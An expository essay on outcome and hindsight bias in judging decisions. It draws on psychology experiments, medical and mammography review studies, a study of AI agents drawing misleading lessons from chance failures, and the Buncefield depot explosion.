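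In another of their experiments, the outcome influenced participants more than the quality of the reasoning did. Participants imagined that a fellow student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each of them would win $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the proportion of red cards in the other was unknown. In one condition, the student drew a black card from the unknown deck and sensibly switched to the half-red deck, but lost again. In another, the student drew a red card from the unknown deck, which was a reason to stay with it, but switched anyway and won again. After the two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

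In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet as a group those seven still gave better ratings to decisions that had turned out well. In the replication, only 44 of 705 people said the outcome should not count, and they too rated successes higher. Most of the others thought it should count. Members of a review panel who are told to ignore the outcome may therefore disagree with the instruction as well as find it difficult to follow.

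### Is the harsh verdict the wrong one?

Caplan and colleagues had no group of reviewers who knew nothing about the injury, so we can't tell from their figures whether severe harm made the anaesthetists too harsh or mild harm made them too lenient. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. In that study, 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, judged four cases with a bad outcome, a good outcome or no stated outcome. For three of the cases, the table shows how many doctors rated the care as adequate.

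| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, almost all of the distortion came from the bad outcome. Most doctors otherwise accepted the care, but most rejected it after a bad outcome. In the chest pain case, few doctors accepted the care to begin with, and the good outcome had the larger effect, making judgments more lenient. This second pattern is less certain because each figure comes from only about 60 doctors. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. A bad outcome seems to affect judgments of obviously sound care less than judgments of merely acceptable care.

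Some of this was hindsight bias. Doctors put the chance of a bad outcome in the abdominal pain case at 15% when they weren't told how it ended and at 32% when they were told it ended badly. In practice, reviewers probably have hindsight bias and outcome bias at once. Legal professionals showed both in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020), in which they judged a company director's conduct with and without knowing that the company had gone bankrupt.

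Judging care too leniently can be more dangerous than judging it too harshly. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, gave 62 supervisors of trainee doctors six cases in which the trainee had settled on one diagnosis without considering or testing for another. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never checks for a blood clot in the lung. The case ends with either the antibiotics working or the patient getting worse because there was a clot.

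Supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average grade for the same oversight was a pass or a fail depending on luck. If a competent trainee should have checked for the clot, 5.25 may be the fairer grade, and the supervisors who gave a pass missed a chance to correct a habit that could kill another patient.

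About 97% of the points in the supervisors' written comments concerned the trainee's process, such as which tests to order, rather than the outcome. Yet the supervisors made more negative points after harm (2.35 per case, compared with 1.80). Someone who read only the comments would see a detailed critique of the trainee's reasoning and could not tell that the patient's bad luck had made it longer.

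Some cases are hard to classify even for experts who know about these biases. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a discussion among 21 specialists about a woman with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and decided to try a constipation medicine before exposing her to radiation from a scan. She returned the next day with an obstruction and needed surgery. If she had turned out to have constipation, most people would have called the doctor's decision good practice.

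The panel agreed that the answer depended on how likely an obstruction had seemed and how urgently it would have needed treatment. These are the right criteria, and neither depends on what actually happened. But someone has to estimate the likelihood after learning about the surgery, so hindsight bias can still affect the estimate.

### One psychiatric case with three endings

For *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran focus groups with doctors in north-west England and north Wales. The groups discussed a psychiatric patient whose story was based on a published investigation into a real homicide. They first considered the risks without knowing what had happened. Halfway through, the researchers told them that the case had ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident, and the doctors reconsidered it.

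The doctors did not change the plan they would have chosen, but they were less confident in it when the outcome surprised them. They also read the case differently depending on the outcome. Those who heard about a homicide began to point to passages about danger to others in the patient's letter that they had given less attention before. Those who heard about a suicide said they had been too sensitive to the danger to others. Those who heard that nothing had happened thought much better of the original management plan.

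These preliminary results come from a sample of ten, so they can't show how common such changes are. They do suggest how reviewers can become harsher without noticing any change in their standards. Fischhoff's students had read the Gurkha passage in much the same way. Committing to a plan beforehand may also have kept the doctors from changing it, but an investigator who hears about the death first would not have made such a commitment.

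### Lessons that language models draw from bad luck

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Increasingly, they write down lessons from their work and read them before the next job. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a chance result can influence an agent's next decision through these lessons.

The experiment used 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task and two tools that could do it. In one setting, the task was the nightly export of sales records, and a log showed that one tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent had used either the better or the worse tool and had either succeeded or hit a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run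 and one note from memory, and chose a tool for the next run.

One failure should hardly matter here, because it would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, while the other stayed at 60.4%. After an unlucky failure of the better tool, the 11 models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time with the lesson written from that failure in memory, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. Lessons from lucky successes of the worse tool had no detectable effect of this kind (0.4% with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note).

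The rate varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading its lesson from the failure, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 27.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus wrote that roughly one run in eight could be expected to fail and advised staying with the better tool.

Much of the effect isn't clearly a mistake. The lesson raised the rate by only about 4 percentage points in the half of the settings where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, compared with about 18 in the other half. Without that statement, an agent could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. But models given the irrelevant note also knew about the failure and almost never switched, so the lesson made the difference, even though it contained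 no new evidence about the tools.

It is also unclear whether the models showed outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense. In three example lessons that led to the worse tool, the model had recommended trying the other tool after an error, which is sensible advice within a single run. In the next session, the model applied that advice to a new run in which nothing had failed yet. Bad luck in one run therefore affected the next, but the model may not have judged the original choice to be bad.

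The instructions may be partly responsible. Nakayashiki adapted them from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses separate instructions after success and failure. After a failure, the model must reflect on why the attempt failed and how to prevent a repeat, which assumes that there is something to fix. Nakayashiki tried two changes:

- A note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%.
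- A single instruction for both outcomes, which also let the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, which stayed between 15% and 18%. None of the failures in the experiment was a sign that a tool had got worse, so a change that taught models to ignore failures would also have scored well.

### Incident reports after severe harm

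An incident investigation usually starts with a similar instruction, to find out what went wrong and stop it happening again. The instruction is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it makes it hard for investigators to conclude that the reviewers did acceptable work and were unlucky. The medical experiments suggest that this becomes harder as the harm gets worse, even if the review was the same. However, the size of the damage made no difference to the mock jurors who judged the derailed train.

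AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises against telling reviewers the outcome when they classify diagnostic mistakes. It recommends that an independent panel assess the process instead. Assessing the process is not enough if reviewers know the outcome. The supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' study wrote almost entirely about process, but the harm still influenced them.

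Severity matters legitimately in one way, because the standard should depend on the harm that an engineer had reason to expect. In the swimming pool example, an engineer who could see from the drawings that a surge of chlorine might kill someone should have checked the pumps more carefully than if the surge could only sting people's eyes. If a surge that could have killed several people only makes one swimmer cough, an investigator should judge the engineer's review as strictly as if those people had died.

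## Re-reading mammograms: blind and informed reviewers compared

The students in the drawbridge experiment all had the engineer's memo, and the anaesthetists all knew that the patient had come to harm, so neither experiment could show whether another competent reviewer would have found the problem without help. Researchers can come close to measuring this in breast cancer screening, because programmes keep the X-ray images (mammograms) and cancer registries later record which women developed cancer.

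An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Most programmes that screen every two years report 8.4 to 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens (Houssami and Hunter, 2017, *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*). Some of these tumours were invisible on the earlier film, because they grew later or because breast tissue hid them. Others left a mark that radiologists overlooked or took to be harmless. To tell these apart, radiologists re-read the earlier film, and they class roughly 20–25% of interval cancers as missed.

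That share depends heavily on what the reviewers know. In a blind review, they re-examine the old films mixed with normal ones and don't know which women later had cancer. In an informed review, they know the woman had cancer and often have a later film that shows where it was. A blind review estimates how often another radiologist would have caught the cancer, while an informed review estimates how often a radiologist can see it after being told it is there.

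### The same 231 cancers, reviewed four ways

In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), Solveig Hofvind and colleagues used both blind and informed review on the same cancers. Six radiologists with 9 to 34 years of experience reviewed mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme, covering 231 interval cancers, 117 screen-detected cancers and 373 normal cases. The radiologists rated their suspicion on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the scores to class each interval cancer as missed, as showing minimal signs on the earlier mammogram, or as a true interval cancer.

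| Type of review | Interval cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|
| Blind, individual radiologists | 46 (19.9%) |
| Blind, pairs of radiologists | 54 (23.4%) |
| Informed, individual radiologists | 83 (35.9%) |
| Informed, by consensus | 78 (33.8%) |

Individual radiologists classed 83 cancers as missed when they knew the outcome and 46 when they did not. So at least 37 of the 83 informed verdicts, or about 45%, depend on the informed design. The number is higher if the informed reviewers passed over any of the 46 cancers that the blind reviewers flagged, because more of the informed verdicts then had no support from the blind review. The same calculation for the pairs and the consensus panel gives at least 24 of 78, or 31%.

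Radiologists reviewing blind flagged 46 of the cancers. For these women, about a fifth of the group, it would be false to say that nobody could have seen anything on the film, because experienced radiologists did see something without knowing that cancer was later diagnosed.

The share of cancers counted as missed depends even more on how many radiologists must agree, and how suspicious they must be, than on whether they are blind. When Hofvind and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if at least four radiologists gave it a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher, 39 cancers qualified (16.8%). When they raised the required score to 4 ("probably malignant"), only three did (1.3%). Opposing lawyers for one of these women and the hospital could therefore cite 35.9% and 1.3%, respectively, from the same films.

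Under the definition of "foreseeable" used here, the 1.3% is close to the share of cancers that most radiologists would have called probable cancer, while the 19.9% is closer to the share in which a second look might have started a discussion. People who say a competent reviewer "would have caught it" usually mean something in between.

### Knowing that there is a cancer and knowing where

An informed reviewer with the later film knows that the woman had cancer, which makes every shadow look more suspicious. The reviewer also knows where the cancer was, and so which shadow to examine. Knowing the location has little to do with hindsight bias as Fischhoff measured it, because anyone finds a small object more easily after being told where it is.

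An experiment in Stockholm by Moberg and colleagues, summarised by McCann (1999) in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, separates blind from informed review fairly well. Reviewers first looked for 59 interval cancers among 416 other films, most of them normal. They also reviewed interval cancers with no other films mixed in, so they knew that every woman had gone on to have cancer. In both reviews, they had to identify the correct site themselves, without the later films.

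The reviewers identified 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers in the mixed set, and 27%, 27% and 25% in the unmixed one. Knowing the outcome nearly doubled the share they classed as missed, even though nobody had told them where the cancers were. Some of the increase was probably due to guesswork. In the unmixed set, one unit picked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the right place. A radiologist who knows that every film comes before a cancer can mark the most suspicious spot each time and will sometimes be right.

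The estimates ranged from 7% to 34%, depending on the method. The 7% includes only the four cancers that every unit found under both methods, while the 34% includes the 20 that a reviewer found in the unmixed set. Those four cancers are good candidates for real errors, since reviewers found them without needing to know the outcome.

Moberg and colleagues also checked whether radiologists judged films from their own unit more leniently, and found no sign that they did. This is mild evidence against the idea that people protect themselves by calling a failure unforeseeable, although McCann points out that the internal reviewers may have known that outsiders were also reviewing the films.

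Even reviewers who don't know which films show a cancer usually know that they are taking part in a review. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, removed this clue as well. They changed the identifiers on old films of 21 interval cancers and added them to the daily work of three experienced radiologists, never more than one a day. The radiologists did not know that any of the films were old. Three of the 21 cancers (14%) counted as missed. The centre's usual review had already classed six of them (29%) as missed. In that review, the radiologists read 17–20 interval cancers mixed with 80 normal films and knew that it was a special exercise.

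A difference of three films could easily be due to chance, and Gordon and colleagues call the study a pilot. They also present the result as support for radiologists defending lawsuits, though 21 films are weak evidence for that purpose. But the result suggests that an ordinary blind review, in which reviewers know they are looking for mistakes, may still overstate what a colleague would have caught on a normal working day.

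In *Interval breast cancers in screening*, Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007) had six radiologists review 20 interval cancers and 80 normal films, with more information at each step. The share of interval cancers they classed as errors rose from 24% to 33% and then to 42%. An older study by Harvey and colleagues looked at a different group, women whose cancer was found by a later mammogram. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports that reviewers in that study saw signs of cancer on 41% of the earlier films when blind to the later findings and on 75% when they knew them.

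The table applies the Norwegian calculation to all of these studies. The last column gives the share of "missed" verdicts that reviewers gave only when they knew more.

| Study | Less informed | More informed | What the more informed reviewers knew | Share that depends on knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofvind and colleagues, individual review | 19.9% | 35.9% | The outcome | 45% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 24% | 42% | The most information of three stages | 43% |
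| Harvey and colleagues | 41% | 75% | The later findings | 45% |
| Moberg and colleagues, averages | 14% | 26% | That every film came before a cancer | 47% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 14% | 29% | That they were taking part in a review | 50% |

The figures agree surprisingly well, but this is partly luck, because the studies varied different kinds of knowledge. Treating "about half" as a constant and applying it to accident reports would be a mistake. The table does show that the informed figure was well above the blind one in several countries and over more than a decade.

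Radiologists also change their minds about films they once passed themselves. In *Screening mammographic interval cancer review* (Godden, Russell and colleagues, 2018), nine readers at English screening units re-read films from women who had later had an interval cancer. In 53 of 85 instances, a reader who had originally passed the film now said that the woman should have been called back for tests. The study included only films on which the review had found something visible, which partly explains the high share. Still, these readers had passed the films themselves, so they could not have meant that they were more careful than the original reader. If a senior engineer looks at a failed design and says "I would have stopped this", the statement may be sincere but still a poor guide to what that engineer would have done.

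### Why a catch rate needs a false alarm rate

Like the very suspicious pool engineer, a reviewer with a high catch rate may also raise many false alarms. Informed reviews can't measure how many, because the reviewers already know which films to be suspicious of.

The radiologists in Ciatto and colleagues' study also classed 19% of the normal films as errors. They presumably did this while still blind, since nobody who knows that a film is normal would report a missed cancer on it. If so, their 24% catch rate in the blind stage is only slightly better than chance, because someone who flagged 19% of the films at random would have caught about 19% of the cancers. With 20 cancers and 80 normal films, these rates give about five correct flags and 15 false ones.

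In Stockholm, the three reviewers caught similar shares of the cancers in the mixed set, but they wrongly recalled anywhere from 3% to 11% of the normal cases. Among 10,000 healthy women, those rates would lead to between 300 and 1,100 unnecessary recalls, depending on the reviewer.

*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), a Norwegian study, shows what can happen when the threshold is very low. Five outside radiologists reviewed scans from a newer technique that images the breast in thin layers. The main group was 91 women whose cancer the programme found at their next screening. In the blind review, the radiologists flagged 39 of these women's earlier scans (42.9%). In the informed review, the same radiologists agreed on only 17 (18.7%) as missed cancers. This is the opposite of the usual pattern and might suggest that hindsight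 made them more lenient.

But in the blind review they also flagged 43 of the 90 normal scans (47.8%), a slightly higher share than among the women who had cancer. A scan counted as flagged if two of the five reviewers scored it at least 2, which means "probably benign", whereas the informed review required an obvious finding at the site of the cancer. At the blind review's threshold, flags didn't distinguish women who would have cancer from women who wouldn't. A critic who quoted only the 42.9% could claim that two in five cancers had been catchable.

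### What counts as a miss

The wording of the categories can change the result even when reviewers read the films the same way. *Reclassification of interval cancers and implications for disclosure of audit* (2004) describes a blind review of interval cancers in Southern Derby, England, when the rules on what to tell patients were about to change. Under the old wording, 54 of 470 cancers were "false negative". Under the new wording, only 20 of these were in the corresponding category, "suspicious features", and the other 34 moved to a category for uncertain or minimal signs.

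England later adopted a rule that deals with hindsight directly. The *BreastCheck Interval Cancer Report 2020*, written by an Irish expert group for Ireland's public health service, the HSE, describes it. Reviewers may call the original reading "unsatisfactory" only if the film looks obviously malignant and all of them would have recalled the woman. If they disagree, or if they think the cancer is obvious only with hindsight, they must choose "satisfactory, with learning points". The screening service has a legal duty to disclose only unsatisfactory readings as safety incidents, but patients in the other categories can still learn what the review found.

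This rule protects radiologists from the worst effects of an informed review, but it relies on reviewers to notice their own hindsight, and the warning in the drawbridge trial had no apparent effect on jurors. The rule also settles every disagreement in favour of the screening service. If four out of five radiologists would have recalled a woman, most people would say that the first readers should have recalled her too, yet under the rule their reading counts as satisfactory. The Irish group reports that reviews under the older English system put an average of 7% of interval cancers in the most serious category, and that the new figure is said to be 1–3%. Without blind readings of the same films, nobody can tell how much of that drop came from removing unfair blame and how much from hiding real mistakes.

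In the studies that the Irish group collected, the share of interval cancers that reviewers classed as missed ranged from about 4% to 40%. The group says the Irish programme doesn't use such classifications to measure its radiologists' performance because they vary so much. Hofvind and colleagues recommend using both blind and informed reviews for teaching, which makes sense, because a radiologist can learn to recognise a faint sign even from a film on which almost nobody would have caught it.

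### Jurors who can see the tumour

In court, the people judging a film normally know the outcome already, as informed reviewers do. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, whom Brady quotes, has written that once a lawyer points to a tumour and it is obvious even to untrained jurors, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist who was paid to find it, especially if the patient died. Expert witnesses usually know the outcome too, so they can't easily correct the jurors' impression.

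If visibility in hindsight were the legal standard, almost every radiologist would eventually fail it. Brady cites a lung cancer screening study by Muhm and colleagues in which 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, including one taken 53 months before.

Berlin cites a Wisconsin appeals court ruling that rejects this standard. The court held that the question was whether the radiologist had used the skill and care of a reasonable radiologist, not whether a reasonable radiologist should have detected the abnormality. A radiologist can follow every proper procedure, look carefully and still fail to see something that is plain afterwards.

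The court was right that one miss doesn't prove carelessness. If 80% of competent radiologists would catch a certain tumour, 20% would miss it. But the court's test could excuse too much, because a radiologist who rushed through a film could also call the miss an error of perception. A blind review can help. If nine out of ten radiologists recall the woman when her film is mixed with normal ones, the original reader should have to explain the miss, for example by fatigue or a very short reading time. If only one in ten recalls her, the film is weak evidence of carelessness, even if the tumour looks clear in court.

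### From films to designs

Blind reviewers in a study are probably more alert than radiologists at work, because cancer is much more common in the mammograms they review. Cancers made up about 48% of the cases in the Norwegian material, but less than 1% of examinations in the Norwegian screening programme from 2017 to 2021. Screening found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations and 1.8 more appeared before the next one, according to Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*. People miss more targets in visual search experiments when targets are rare, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. The 19.9% may therefore overestimate what a second radiologist would have caught in routine work.

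Interval cancers are the ones left after radiologists have found the easier ones, so the 19.9% also isn't the catch rate for breast cancer in general. This makes interval cancers a better comparison for disasters, which also come from the flaws left after reviewers have removed those they could find. A programme can have very good reviewers and still have a long list of failures that look obvious afterwards.

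Reading a mammogram is nevertheless a much better-defined task than reviewing a design. A radiologist knows what kind of thing to look for, has the whole image, and can learn from a biopsy whether there was a cancer. The pool engineer must first think of the possibility of a chlorine surge. Someone who knows about the accident knows both the kind of flaw and its location, so hindsight should help more than it does with mammograms. On the other hand, an engineer can ask questions, do calculations and request a test, which may soon turn a guess into a firm finding. The 45% share therefore can't simply be applied to written plans, and their catch rates need separate evidence.

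Blind review also needs comparable normal cases to mix with the failed one. Screening programmes have thousands of normal films, but someone investigating a chemical plant failure would struggle to find enough similar plants that never failed, and many reviewers would recognise the failed plant from the news.

### What an AI score on an old film establishes

Recent reviews use image-reading software alongside human readers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, used films from a Swiss screening programme taken between 2010 and 2019. Three radiologists re-read the interval-cancer films mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where the cancers were, and discussed any film that one of them found suspicious. They classed 37 of 119 interval cancers (31.1%) as potentially missed.

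That label covers several different histories. The original radiologists had discussed 23 of the 37 films at a consensus meeting and had sent 15 of the women for further examinations, some including a biopsy, which found no cancer. The other 14 films had passed without discussion. The study lacked the later films and the exact position of the tumours, so the re-readers may sometimes have flagged a harmless spot in a breast that had a cancer elsewhere.

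Subelack and colleagues then ran ProFound AI, a commercial program that rates how strongly a mammogram suggests cancer on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how many mammograms scored 50 or more.

| Films | Score of 50 or more |
|---|---|
| Interval cancers that the radiologists classed as potentially missed | 51.4% |
| Interval cancers on which the radiologists saw nothing that warranted further tests | 13.4% |
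| Reference group of women without cancer | 13.4% |

The program scored each film from the image alone, so a high score is useful evidence that something on the old film looked suspicious without hindsight. The first row supports the radiologists' judgment that many of these films showed something. A language model, by contrast, may already have read how an accident ended.

Subelack and colleagues conclude that the program can also identify some cancers that are invisible to radiologists. But at this threshold, it flagged the films in the second row no more often than films from women without cancer, so the flags could all be false alarms. The comparison is rough because the figures for the reference group come from the manufacturer and from a different population.

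A high score also doesn't show that the program found the tumour. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, compared the markings of another program, Transpara, with the true sites of 46 interval cancers. The program gave 27 of them an intermediate or high score, but in 11 of those its strongest marking was in the wrong place. If those 11 women had been called back for tests because of their scores, doctors might have examined a harmless spot and reassured them.

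A correct flag helps only if somebody acts on it. The Swiss programme has since introduced ProFound AI as a third reader, and films with high scores go to a consensus meeting. But radiologists had already discussed more than half of the interval cancers with scores of 50 or more at such a meeting, and had failed to find the cancer. A high score also doesn't show that the original radiologists were careless, since they didn't have the program.

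The program would raise many false alarms. The Swiss screening programme had 268 interval cancers among 151,233 women, or about 18 per 10,000. At a threshold of 50, the program would flag four or five of those 18, along with about 1,340 women without cancer. These figures don't measure its overall value, because it would also flag many cancers that radiologists find anyway, but they show that a high score is weak evidence of cancer in any one film. Martiniussen and colleagues found a similar problem with two other programs, where slightly less than 90% of the films in the top 5% of scores did not show a cancer.

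They also examined 120 films that both programs had put in the top 5%, from women who had no cancer for the next six years. Radiologists who could compare the films with earlier ones gave 56 of 60 the lowest suspicion score. Without earlier films, they did so for only 35 of 60. These radiologists knew that the women had stayed healthy, which may have made the spots look less suspicious, just as knowing about a cancer has the opposite effect.

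*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software detected 25.0% of interval cancers with a false alarm rate of 5.7%, compared with 4.8% for the first human reader. A fair judgment needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and together they are much better evidence than a high score on one woman's film that a different reviewer could have caught some of these cancers.

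## The Buncefield explosion: a failure mode the industry had ruled out

Investigators at a destroyed oil depot can't arrange a blind review, so they have to use documents and testimony to judge what people could have foreseen. The explosion at the Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, near London, is a hard case because engineers had good reasons not to expect such a violent blast, but the people running the depot had plenty of warning that a tank might overflow.

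### How the tank overflowed

According to the High Court judgment on the civil claims, *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (Steel, 2009), a pipeline began delivering 8,400 cubic metres of petrol to Tank 912 on the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005. The tank had room for only 4,971, so someone in the control room had to switch the flow to another tank before morning.

A gauge measured the level of the petrol and displayed it on a screen. At about 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the tank as 96% full while the petrol continued to rise. The gauge also controlled three alarms, so none of them sounded.

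The last safeguard was an independent switch near the top of the tank, which should have sounded an alarm and closed the pipeline valves. *Buncefield*, which the regulators (the Competent Authority) published after the criminal trials, explains why it failed. Technicians tested the switch by moving a lever, which they then had to padlock in a horizontal position. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch stopped working. The maintenance firm's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and left it off. The low position had no use on this tank, and the manufacturer later added a pin to block it.

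Petrol began to pour from the roof vents at about 05:20, or at 05:37 according to the Competent Authority. It struck a metal plate and a stiffening ring on the way down and broke into droplets, which evaporated quickly. In the cold, damp and almost windless air, the vapour formed a white mist that spread until it was about 360 metres across.

The cloud exploded at 06:01, after about 300 tonnes of petrol had escaped. The explosion was probably the largest in peacetime Europe up to then, and the fire burned for five days. The blast injured 43 people but killed nobody, mainly because it happened early on a Sunday, when most of the roughly 16,500 people who worked on the industrial estate next door were away.

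Engineers measure a blast by its overpressure, the rise in air pressure as it passes. The independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reported in 2006 that a method then in use would have predicted an overpressure of 20–50 millibars in the open car parks beside the depot, enough to break windows and cause minor structural damage. Its best estimate of the actual overpressure there was 700–1,000 millibars, which would destroy any unreinforced building.

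### What the safety reviews assumed

Safety planners at depots like Buncefield assumed the main danger was a fire in a pool of spilled petrol. Each group of tanks stood inside a bund, a wall meant to hold any spill while firefighters brought the fire under control. According to the Board, planners did not consider a huge vapour cloud from a storage tank credible enough to influence decisions about nearby land. They had considered a vapour cloud at the gantry where road tankers loaded, but judged it less dangerous to the public than a large pool fire.

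Until the mid-1990s the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumed that a petrol fire would stay inside the bund, the wall around the tanks. In 1996 it began to assume that a tank could fail suddenly and send burning petrol over the wall. Even so, the zone in which local planners had to consult the regulator about new buildings shrank from 250 metres to 190 that year, and to 185 in 2001. The regulator's calculations had become more careful, but they were still based on a fire rather than an explosion like the one at Buncefield.

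In 2003 the depot's operator submitted a safety report that named Tank 912 as the source of the major accident scenario. The operator chose that tank because it held petrol, stood between two similar tanks and was close to the site boundary. The scenario was a fire or a catastrophic failure of the tank. Steel found that the report did not cover the combination of events that caused the explosion, although in hindsight the choice of tank looks like a prediction.

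The reviewers were following the accepted standard, which was based on sound physics. When petrol vapour burns in the open, the hot gases can expand freely, so the flame moves at perhaps 10 metres a second and the overpressure is only about 14 millibars. A strong blast normally requires obstacles such as dense pipework, which stir up the gas and make the flame accelerate, and the car parks had almost no obstacles of this kind.

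In the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, published in 2007, specialists with damage surveys, camera footage and test results could not find one scenario that explained everything about the blast. They thought that trees and undergrowth along a lane might have accelerated the flame. Hindsight bias usually depends on a good causal story, and these specialists lacked a complete one even though they knew the outcome. That is strong evidence that a reviewer could not have predicted the force of the blast beforehand.

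The Health and Safety Executive's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1* and the Competent Authority also conclude that nobody would have anticipated such a severe explosion. Their opinion deserves less weight because the Executive, which is half of the Competent Authority, had assumed a pool fire in its own policy.

### Earlier explosions at other depots

Lord Newton, who chaired the Board, wrote in 2007 that it had at first accepted the common view among British experts that the event was unprecedented. It soon learned of other explosions involving large clouds of petrol vapour. The Board had listed seven incidents with similarities to Buncefield, and in four of them a petrol storage tank had overflowed during filling.

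| Place and year | Petrol released | What the Board recorded about the blast |
|---|---|---|
| Newark, New Jersey, 1983 | 80–265 tonnes | High overpressure in an area with relatively few obstacles |
| Naples, 1985 | 700 tonnes | At least 480 millibars, among more obstacles |
| Jacksonville, Florida, 1993 | 132 tonnes | High overpressure |
| Laem Chabang, Thailand, 1999 | Not known | High overpressure, relatively few obstacles |

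Newark is the most troubling precedent because the blast was strong even though there was little to accelerate the flame. At Naples, the overpressure was almost ten times the highest the standard method would have predicted for the Buncefield car parks. Accounts of both accidents were in print by 1999.

The Board thought the obstacles at Naples might make that case irrelevant and that the resemblance to the others might be superficial. Nobody seems to have investigated the earlier explosions thoroughly. The list is also a product of hindsight, since its compilers knew to look for petrol, overfilled tanks and still air. None of these accidents was as direct a warning as one about the exact hazard at a particular plant, such as the tsunami estimate in the files at Fukushima.

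Whether the vapour cloud was foreseeable therefore depends on the reviewer. It would have been unreasonable to expect a consultant writing one depot's safety report with the accepted method to overturn that method. The regulator's specialists had years to revise their policy. It was reasonable to expect them to study foreign accidents and to treat a large cloud from an overfilled tank as a credible failure mode, even though they had no method that would have predicted the force of this explosion.

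### A gauge that stuck 14 times

A spill of 300 tonnes of petrol was clearly worth preventing even if nobody predicted an explosion, and the depot had repeated trouble with the equipment meant to prevent spills. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005.

Similar failures had nearly caused spills two years earlier. In August 2003 the gauge on another tank stuck, and the petrol rose four metres above the reading before the independent switch stopped the flow. The terminal manager warned staff by email that there could have been a major accident. In November a supervisor noticed that the gauge on a third tank was not moving, but assumed the delivery had stopped. Filling continued for another hour until the independent alarm went off. The automatic cut-off did not work, because staff had bypassed it while they waited for parts.

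The switches were unreliable too. One busy petrol tank operated without a working switch for at least nine months. The supervisors knew about the problem, and one asked for a backup switch. According to a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), staff didn't trust the gauges and suspected that the switches would not stop the flow, so they set a timer for when a tank should be nearly full.

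The figure of 14 is damning, but investigators compiled it after the explosion. Staff had recorded only some of the failures, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. Supervisors could often fix the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. A supervisor who had done this several times without trouble may have seen a sticking gauge as a nuisance rather than a danger. The Competent Authority also doesn't report how often gauges stuck at depots that never had an accident, which makes it harder to tell how unusual 14 times was.

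This explains the supervisors' behaviour but is a weaker excuse for the company's, because the depot had an electronic defect log that would have shown the pattern if staff had used it properly and managers had checked it. A competent manager with several weeks to review the records could have found that both safeguards against an overfill were unreliable, so the overfill was foreseeable by the definition used here.

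### What the courts decided

No court ruled on whether anyone should have foreseen such a violent explosion. Total, the oil company that ran the site, first argued in the civil case that blast damage to buildings more than 451 metres from a point near the tank was unforeseeable. Steel called this a "rather remarkable contention". Total dropped the argument on the third day of the trial. According to *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Downstream UK Plc* (2009), a briefing by the law firm Fenwick Elliott on the later costs ruling, the judge thought the argument weak but not hopeless.

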